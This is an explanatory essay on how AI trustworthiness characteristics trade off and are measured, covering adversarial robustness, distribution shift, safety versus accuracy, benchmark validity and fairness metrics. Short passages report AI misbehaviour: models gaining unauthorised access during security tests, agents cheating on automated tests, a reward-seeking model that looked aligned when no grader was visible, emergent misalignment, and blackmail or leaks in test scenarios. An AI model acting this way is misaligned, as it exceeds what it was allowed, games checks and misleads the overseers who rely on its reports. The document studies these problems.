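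However, comparing robust models only with each other doesn't show how much less accurate they are than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained models. On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, depending on the dataset and type of attack. This is partly because the best ordinary models have better designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average. About half of these matches were only approximate, but the average gap for exact matches was still 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

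The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, but work from late 2026 shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images. One of these classifiers has 79% standard accuracy and 53% accuracy under attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on ordinary images as a frequent tradeoff for robustness.

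New training methods sometimes improve both accuracy and robustness, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports for its own method compared with earlier ones. This is compatible with a trade-off, because the earlier methods evidently did not achieve the best possible combination of the two. A developer using the better method may still have to give up some accuracy for more robustness.

Larger models are only moderately more robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality,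 design and training objective matter more than size alone.

Whether robustness is worth the loss in standard accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. With the CIFAR-10 figures of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust model gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter at least 23% of the inputs. For the 2024 leader, the break-even point is about 7% when compared with an ordinary model that has 99.5% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which favours the ordinary model, because an attacker will choose the mistakes that do the most damage. Still, it suggests that a spam filter, which faces attackers constantly, needs this kind of robustness much more than a triage model does.

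### When the data change

Early evidence suggested that accuracy and robustness to distribution shift go together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and shifted data. After a standard rescaling, the models' two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line.

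| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar photographs | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection of similar photographs | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |

A hospital group that found such a pattern could pick the best triage model at one site and expect it to be the best at the others. It couldn't expect the model to stay as accurate, because the fitted line generally lies below the line of equal accuracy. A model could fall from 95% to 85% accuracy and still fit the line perfectly.

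Miller and colleagues already reported exceptions. The most worrying involved models that detect breast cancer in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed the samples differently.

Later work found cases where the relation reverses, and models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this in several real datasets and warns that researchers who select models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the most robust ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse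 the relation.

A shortcut can cause the reversal too. Suppose ambulances bring mostly urgent cases to one hospital but also bring patients to another for routine appointments. A triage model that relies heavily on arrival by ambulance will be more accurate at the first hospital and less accurate at the second. The weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues are similar. They are useful in ordinary conditions, but relying on them lowers accuracy when someone or something changes them.

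An average can hide such failures. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from several sources, then tested them on X-rays from a new source. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar sources and on the new one was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

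Salaudeen and colleagues used a program to search for images that make the correlation negative, so the search itself could explain why they found some. To guard against this, they checked the subsets on models that had played no part in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The subsets also vary a lot in size. In a dataset of photographs and drawings, the subset with a negative correlation contained only around 6% of the images. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive correlation as "often" a result of lumping different cases together, but in the published version they write only that it "can be".

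The results also depend on which shifts researchers choose to test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* found that most of the leading test sets lack the kind of change that would expose a harmful shortcut. If so, the near-perfect linear relationships reported in 2021 arose partly because the tests were mild.

Some methods let a hospital predict how well a model will do at a new site without labelling new cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when groups of cases differ in strong but misleading correlations, which is when a prediction would be most useful. It is safer to label some local cases and measure accuracy directly.

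### Language models and computation at run time

Robust error is harder to define for language models, because text has no obvious equivalent of ε. A small change to a pixel rarely affects what an image shows, but deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain" changes the correct urgency level, while a completely rewritten sentence may keep its meaning. Testers therefore have to specify which changes should not affect the answer, and two tests with different lists of changes aren't comparable.

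Distribution shift is easier to test in text, and the results resemble those for images. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a classifier that separates fake news from real. When the articles covered new topics, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fake and real articles) fell from 99.1% to 94.8%, and its threshold for calling an article fake became unusable without adjustment. Articles from a different period caused almost no loss. Calling this classifier "robust" would be roughly true for changes in period but misleading for changes in topic.

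Salaudeen and colleagues also tested 710 text classifiers that use language models from BERT to GPT-2 to detect toxic online comments. On about half of the comments, classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on new data. These results show that the problem isn't confined to images, but they are weak evidence about the models behind today's chatbots, because BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards.

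*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examines whether a model can become more robust by using more computation at run time. It remains unclear whether the extra computation narrows the gap between standard and robust accuracy. To find out, a tester would have to give the same model increasing amounts of computation and record both accuracies each time. She should also let the attacker use more computation, since real attackers can do the same.

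### One entry, two entries or a joint report

NIST had some reason to merge accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", because robustness is worthless without accuracy, as the model that assigns everyone level 3 shows. But under a single entry, a supplier can report excellent accuracy and never mention robustness. TS 5723 lists the two separately, which makes the omission easier to notice. Even then, a supplier could take each figure from a different version of its product. For CIFAR-10, it could quote a standard accuracy of 99.5% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, which come from two different models.

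It therefore matters less whether a list has one entry or two than whether it requires developers to report the figures together, for the same version of the system. A useful report would contain:

- accuracy on ordinary cases that are representative of the intended use, which NIST already asks for;
- accuracy in each new setting where the buyer plans to use the system, with separate figures for important groups;
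- accuracy under attack, if attacks are plausible, with the permitted changes, the method of attack and the date;
- the accuracy of a comparable model without robustness training, as Bunzel recommends, so that the buyer can see what robustness costs.

The date is necessary because a test can only show that known attacks fail, and somebody may find a better one. RobustBench lists a model whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% in the standard test to 7.4% under a stronger attack. Even a model near the top of the list dropped from 75.3% to 73.1%.

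The list should also stop using "robustness" for both attacks and distribution shift, since progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. NIST could keep distribution shift under "valid and reliable" and leave attacks under "secure and resilient", where it already puts adversarial examples. The security entry would then also need NIST's warning that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, because much of the evidence for that tension concerns attacks.

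Reporting accuracy and robustness together can change which system a buyer prefers. Suppose one triage model catches 98.6% of heart attacks at the main hospital but only 90% at the sister hospital, while another catches 97.8% and 96%. The hospital requires 98% and tests only at the main site, so it would reject the second model. But if both sites see the same number of heart attacks, the second model would miss 62 in every 2,000 and the first 114.

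## Why an accurate and robust system can still be unsafe

A hospital that chooses a model that misses 62 heart attacks over one that misses 114 makes its patients safer, and it needs only accuracy figures to make that choice. But a system that makes few mistakes, in unfamiliar settings as well as familiar ones, can still be unsafe if harm comes from something other than mistakes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) rejects a broad version of the view that fewer mistakes mean less harm, which it describes as the assumption that progress in AI is a "rising tide that lifts all boats".

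In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls it a misconception that reliable systems are safe. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, which includes the machine, the people who operate it and the place where they use it. Her simplest example is a gun. When someone fires it in a deserted area, pointing it away from himself, it is both reliable and safe. The gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it there is extremely dangerous, and no test of the gun would show this difference.

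### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander left Earth in January 1999 and never reported from the surface of Mars. Nobody knows for certain what happened. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, gives the most likely sequence:

1. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that sent a signal when the leg touched the ground. The software then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.
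2. The legs unfolded during the descent. Sensors of this type give a brief false signal when that happens. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software's designers made no provision for it.
3. The software treated the false signal as a landing.
4. At a height of 40 metres, where the software began to use the sensor data, it shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 80 km/h.

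In *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, Thomas comments, "No component failed!" That is slightly too strong, because the software was also supposed to guard against premature touchdown signals, although the people who wrote it didn't know which signal to expect. MIT lecture notes quote a further requirement that the lander ignore touchdown data until it was 12 metres above the surface. This would hardly have helped if the software had already stored the false signal, because the engines would then have stopped at 12 metres.

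The lander accident mainly refutes the narrow idea that parts which meet their specifications add up to a safe whole. It is weaker evidence against equating safety with accuracy, because the lander was arguably inaccurate when it registered a landing while still 40 metres up. Leveson's example of a chemical plant is stronger evidence. The plant can reliably produce the right chemicals every day while polluting the area around it, and more accurate production wouldn't make it safer for the neighbours.

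Getting the parts right still matters, even though it isn't enough to make a system safe. Leveson overstates her case when she writes in her Communications of the ACM column that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Two of the five spacecraft losses in her study seem to have come from ordinary mistakes. An engineer entered a wrong constant into a Titan rocket's software, and a ground software file for the Mars Climate Orbiter contained thruster data in English units instead of metric ones.

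A hospital could have an accident like the lander's. Suppose the triage model correctly gives level 4 to a man with mild stomach pain, and the queue software correctly places him behind the urgent cases. An hour later his appendix bursts. Both programs worked as intended, but the man still came to harm because nobody had specified that waiting patients should be reassessed.

### Whether to assess the model or the system

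*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two groups of specialists. Traditional safety engineers assess a system under the conditions in which people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Researchers who work on the most advanced general AI models usually assess the model apart from any particular use, asking, for example, whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

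Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the second approach often rests on a mistaken assumption, that safety is a property of the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for harm. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it. This is compatible with Leveson's view. A few lines of code would probably have saved the Mars Polar Lander, but an engineer could have discovered the need for them only by considering the legs, sensors and engines together.

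### Fewer errors and more harm

Accuracy usually counts every error equally, but NIST warns that some failures do more harm than others. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose two triage models each assess the same 10,000 patients and can make two kinds of error. A false alarm wastes ten minutes of a doctor's time and counts as 1 unit of harm, while a missed emergency counts as 100.

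expected harm = false alarms × 1 + missed emergencies × 100

| Per 10,000 patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| False alarms | 280 | 595 |
| Missed emergencies | 20 | 5 |
| Harm | 2,280 | 1,095 |
| Harm if a missed emergency costs only 10 | 480 | 645 |

Model A makes half as many errors as model B but does about twice as much harm. It is the worse choice if a missed emergency is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

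Weighting each error by the harm it causes could preserve the link between accuracy and safety, but the weights depend on the hospital. Suppose a nurse rechecks everyone in the waiting room every 15 minutes and catches most missed emergencies early, so the average harm per missed emergency drops from 100 to 10. Model A is now the safer choice (last row), although neither model has changed. A developer who tests the models in a laboratory can count the errors but can't know how much harm they will cause.

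### Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim

Models A and B do harm when they make mistakes. A system can also do harm by skilfully doing something its developers never wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation. The paper defines this as a system keeping its abilities in a new setting but acting as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

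Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the AI player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the player still competently reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the player got the coin in 59% of levels. This is weak evidence that the player was seeking the coin, because a baseline player got it in 56% of levels and a player can easily run into a coin that happens to be in its way.

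In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a player to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had favoured neither colour nor shape.

The CoinRun player is robust if performance means surviving and finishing the level, but not if it means collecting coins, so its robustness is debatable. Langosco and colleagues called this kind of failure an "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. The remedy, more varied training, was also typical of work on robustness. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the player to find them anywhere.

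Even if safety follows from robustness when testers measure the right kind of performance, somebody first has to realise that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" could be different goals. The lander's designers had a similar problem with the false leg signal. Such an oversight becomes more serious as a system becomes more skilful, because the system can then do more in pursuit of the wrong aim.

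In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, but concluded that they had pursued it recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

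Both sides of the argument about models and systems can cite these incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It also believes a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail, and its newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulation of one incident.

Good test results may not even show that a system is accurate. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work.

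### Systems that are harmless because they do little

A system can also avoid harm by being useless. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphone apps for a user. They presented each agent with nearly 700 situations where the next tap could do harm, such as by paying for a subscription the user hadn't approved, and recorded whether the agent acted safely, acted unsafely or did nothing useful.

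An agent called AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action only 9.5% of the time, but it took the safe action only 19.0% of the time. It did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%, so its low rate of unsafe actions is not strong evidence of safety. Two more capable agents, MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks (52.8% and 53.0%). At risky moments, however, MobileAgent 3.5 took the unsafe action 34.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from their performance on ordinary tasks.

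Stopping is safe only in some settings. A phone agent that freezes on a payment page does no damage, but a lander that shuts off its engines in mid-air crashes. The triage model can safely leave a patient unranked only if a nurse is free to do the ranking instead.

The table gives a case for each combination. The triage examples are invented.

| Combination | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unsafe | Triage model A, with no rechecks | It is right about 97% of patients but misses four times as many emergencies as model B |
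| Robust but unsafe | The CoinRun player, if lives depended on the coin | It copes well with new levels and runs past the coin |
| Safe but inaccurate | AutoGLM 9B, approximately | It rarely takes the unsafe action, mostly because it does nothing useful |
| Accurate, robust and safe | A triage model with high detection rates at both hospitals, where nurses recheck everyone who waits | It makes few serious errors, and staff catch most of them in time |

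### Emergent misalignment

Goal misgeneralisation can happen when training leaves the aim ambiguous. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

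Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, from health to mathematics. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

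The programming experiments suggest that accuracy does not bring safety, even though training a model to be wrong about cars made it dangerous in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that insecure code did not produce the effect when the training examples presented it as educational. If flaws in the code were enough to cause the change, the educational version should have caused it too. Insecure code can also run well and pass a test of whether it works.

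Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model and found patterns of activity that correspond to kinds of character, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

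Work from 2026 supports this explanation but suggests that the repair is less simple. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a group of such patterns while fine-tuning a mid-sized model cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers some reassurance. Fine-tuning on human-written texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, though artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

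Most of these experiments measure a model's written answers to a few dozen questions, so they are weak evidence about what it would do with real tools. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) did test actions in simulations in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They found that a model trained on tasks that rewarded cheating became severely misaligned but looked aligned when there was no sign of a grader.

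### Whether safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable chat models also do better on safety benchmarks. They combined each of 26 models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, using a weighted sum that captured 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

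| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and altered sentences | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
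| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. On the moral tests, they found that more capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but more inclined to flatter the user.

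However, a high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is unrelated to safety. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer, even if safety research didn't cause the improvement. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and their point is more about where to spend effort than about what safety is. They expect such problems to shrink as models improve, and advise researchers to work on problems that will persist.

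The figure of around half also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising advanced AI, but few people would otherwise call it a safety test. WMDP is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so a strong negative correlation is almost inevitable. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

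Later evidence still gives little support to the idea that more capable models are safer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers added 19 more models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether the relationship had changed.

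Blackmail or a leak made up 85% of Mistral-Large's decisions and 1% of o3-mini's. Safety varied between developers even among models with similar knowledge scores, so a buyer couldn't have used those scores to predict how a model would behave in these scenarios. The differences between developers could reflect how they train their models, but a comparison of finished products can't establish that.

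### Where official texts put safety

In a 2021 response to NIST, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, said that safety had no agreed definition. They described part of the work of safety as building systems that remain under human control and open to outside evaluation. Official texts differ in where they place safety, and each placement leaves something out.

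NIST lists "safe" separately from "valid and reliable", which makes it clear that a valid system may be unsafe. The drawback is that an organisation can give the two characteristics to different departments. Its engineers might select triage model A for its accuracy, and the safety team would then have to work with that choice. NIST partly guards against this by asking testers, in its section on validity and reliability, to consider how harmful different failures are.

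The EU's expert group combined "technical robustness and safety" in a single requirement. This grouping suits the lander, which needed to cope with an unexpected signal. But a system like the CoinRun player would produce plenty of strong evidence of robustness, which the shared heading makes easy to mistake for evidence of safety. The heading also implies that safety is a technical matter, when it can depend on people, such as the nurse who rechecks the waiting room.

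Article 15 of the AI Act groups accuracy and robustness with cybersecurity. This draws attention to attackers, who played no part in the loss of the lander. The article's title does not mention safety, and the duty to manage risks to health and safety is in Article 9. A developer could truthfully report model A's 97% under Article 15. The 20 missed emergencies should then come up in the risk assessment under Article 9, but the developer sells to many hospitals and may not know which of them recheck waiting patients.

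Moving safety to another heading wouldn't solve this problem. The developer would have to report false alarms and missed emergencies separately, and each hospital would have to find out what usually happens to a patient after each kind of error. A hospital with both sets of figures could work out whether model A or model B is safer for its patients.

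## Whether the characteristics can be measured and combined

The comparison between triage models A and B worked because a hospital can count missed emergencies and false alarms and express the harm from both in the same units. Most other characteristics lack these advantages. No instrument measures fairness or privacy directly, and there is no agreed figure for how much privacy would make up for a given amount of unfairness.

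### From a word to a verdict

An assessor must take five steps to determine whether a triage model is fair enough to use. She chooses a meaning for "fair" (the concept), describes what would count as evidence of it (the measurable construct), picks a formula (the metric), sets a limit (the threshold) and decides what to do with the model (the decision). Mistakes in the early steps are hard to notice later because the final figure looks equally exact with or without them.

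*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its account of the early steps from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can see, such as intelligence or social status. Every measurement depends on assumptions about how the unseen thing relates to something observable. Even measuring height requires some assumptions. A tester has to decide whether shoes count, and heights taken from dating websites will be too high, especially for men. In Britain, a benefits system calculated people's monthly income by adding up the wages they received within a one-month window, on the wrong assumption that each window contained one payday. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and got less help as a result.

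Measuring fairness also requires such choices, starting with what fairness means. Suppose one hospital manager thinks equally ill patients should have an equal chance of a high urgency level, whatever their ethnic group. Another thinks the model should send the same share of each group straight to a doctor. If one group is older and has more heart attacks, no useful model can do both. Jacobs and Wallach point out that such disputes are about values, though they look like arguments about formulas. They want people to debate the values openly, because the patients affected can hardly join in when the argument is mathematical.

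If the hospital decides that equally ill patients should have equal chances, it needs to know how ill each patient was. The cost of a patient's later treatment is already in the accounts, but it depends on access to care as well as on need. Many models in the US healthcare system used this cost as a proxy for need when selecting patients for extra care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

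A bad proxy can hide unfairness completely. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who urgently need care, and a hospital defines urgent cases as those whose later treatment costs more than $5,000. Treatment exceeds that amount for 90 patients in the group with good access to care, but for only 60 in the group with poor access. A model that flags exactly these patients detects 100% of urgent cases in both groups by the hospital's definition, but it detects only 90% of the patients who urgently need care in the first group and 60% in the second.

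So the hospital asks a panel of doctors to judge from each file, a month later, how urgent the case had been. This is better, though the panel can read only what staff wrote down at the time. As its metric, the hospital takes the gap between the two groups in the share of emergencies that the model missed. Over a year, the model misses 20 of 1,000 emergencies in the larger group and 9 of 200 in the smaller one:

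gap = 4.5% − 2.0% = 2.5 percentage points

With so few cases, chance could explain the whole difference. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 points, so the model might be slightly better for the smaller group or much worse. To narrow the margin to one point either way, the hospital would need about 6,700 emergencies from the smaller group instead of 200.

If the hospital had set its limit at one percentage point, the measured gap would exceed it, though the true gap might not. As with the 98% requirement for heart attacks, no amount of data can settle what the limit should be. Whether to keep using the model also depends on the alternative. If nurses working without it miss 3% of emergencies in the larger group and 9% in the smaller one, switching it off for failing the test would leave both groups worse off. The hospital might keep the model, have a nurse recheck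 low-urgency patients in the smaller group, and collect more cases.

### Testing the test

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. It is reliable, in the sense used here, if repeating it when nothing has changed gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a statistical model that scored an experienced New York teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching had almost certainly not changed that much.

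*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade other models' answers, attributes a measure's unreliability to random errors and its invalidity to systematic errors. A grader that always prefers the longer answer would be very reliable but still a poor judge of quality.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. The table applies each aspect to the hospital's fairness measure.

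| Aspect | What the hospital should ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do experienced nurses find the gap plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the gap in missed emergencies cover everything the hospital means by fairness, or should it include waiting times? |
| Convergent validity | Does the result agree with other sound measures, such as how many patients in each group collapse while waiting? |
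| Discriminant validity | Could the gap reflect something else, such as one group coming mostly at night, when staff record less? |
| Predictive validity | Does the group with more missed emergencies also have more deaths in the following month? |
| Hypothesis validity | Is the gap wider where doctors would expect it, for example among patients who needed an interpreter? |
| Consequential validity | What will happen to patients if the hospital judges models by this figure? |

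A measure's agreement with a second measure is reassuring only if the second is sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime and treats an arrest as evidence that the person committed a crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other software that treats arrests the same way, but both sets of scores could be wrong because police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones.

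### How often researchers check

Researchers who write about trustworthiness rarely report such checks. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 34 of the 43 conference papers they reviewed included no explicit verification or validation. Verification here means confirming with objective evidence that a system has a characteristic, and validation means confirming it under real conditions of use. Five of the other nine papers relied on surveys, which capture people's opinions of a system better than its behavior.

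The papers also concentrated on a few characteristics. Transparency came up in 21 of them, and accountability and explainability in 12 each, but robustness in only four and safety in three. (Mehrotra and colleagues count explainability as an ISO characteristic, although it isn't on the TS 5723 list.)

Many papers confused trust with trustworthiness. Three measured trustworthiness with questionnaires, and seven by people's reliance on the system, such as how often participants agreed with its answers. Nine used technical figures such as precision. Both kinds of measurement are useful, but questionnaires and reliance measure people's trust, whereas technical figures measure the system itself. The locum who trusts the triage model because of its screen would also rate a worse version highly in a questionnaire.

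These numbers are weak evidence of how well engineers test AI systems in general. Mehrotra and colleagues searched two conferences for papers containing the word "trustworthiness" and found 241 candidates. Their search would have missed a careful study of robustness that never used the word, and safety researchers often publish elsewhere. The choice of conferences clearly affects the results, because reliability was far more common than accountability in the much larger collection of Toney-Wails and colleagues. Both conferences also draw heavily on Western institutions.

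Tests of language models tend to be more formal, but they have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
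| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". This isn't necessarily a fault, since people disagree about harm, and a researcher who states her definition lets others see what she measured. The last row is more worrying, because without an estimate of uncertainty a buyer can't tell whether a gap between two models, such as the hospital's 2.5 points, is real or due to chance in the sample.

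Bean and colleagues also found that fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many contained material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which can introduce hidden limits. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model can fail these by getting the format wrong.

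In Bean and colleagues' study, when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Mehrotra and colleagues began at 0.62 on a similar scale and reached 0.91 after repeated discussion. Experts evidently find it hard to agree even on whether a paper contains evidence of validity, so Bean and colleagues' exact percentages deserve some caution.

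*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says that construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation, and that errors compound when an automated evaluation has several stages. If one program summarises what an AI agent did and another grades the summary, an error by either can make the grade wrong. Some researchers have begun to apply the older tools directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' concern that some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability can also be described as a concern about discriminant validity.

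### Checklists, toolkits and test suites

The most detailed attempt to break trustworthiness into parts came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley. Jessica Newman's *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in January 2023 as a companion to NIST's framework and sorts 150 properties into seven stages of a system's life cycle, starting with planning. Newman developed it over a year from papers, policy documents, interviews and a July 2022 expert workshop, according to Knowledgespeak's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*.

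Sorting the properties by stage helps a team raise questions while it can still act on the answers. The developers of the triage model could easily exclude some patients' records before training, but would struggle to remove the influence of those records afterwards. However, a longer list of properties mostly helps define trustworthiness. To measure it, the team still has to find a metric and a threshold for each property, and doing this for 150 properties would be a lot of work for a hospital.

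Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit launched by the government's media and communications regulator in 2022, goes further in providing metrics. It organises its checks under 11 principles. Software tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness, and for the others a company answers questions about its procedures and cites documents as evidence. Its reports therefore mix measured error rates with signed policies, which are weaker evidence of what happens in practice. AI Verify doesn't set ethical standards for a system to pass, so the company or its customers must set the thresholds.

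Researchers have also built suites that test language models on several characteristics. DecodingTrust (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile instructions. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on six dimensions. Those results are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. TrustGen (2025) generates new test items instead of relying on a fixed set, and also covers image generators and models that interpret images.

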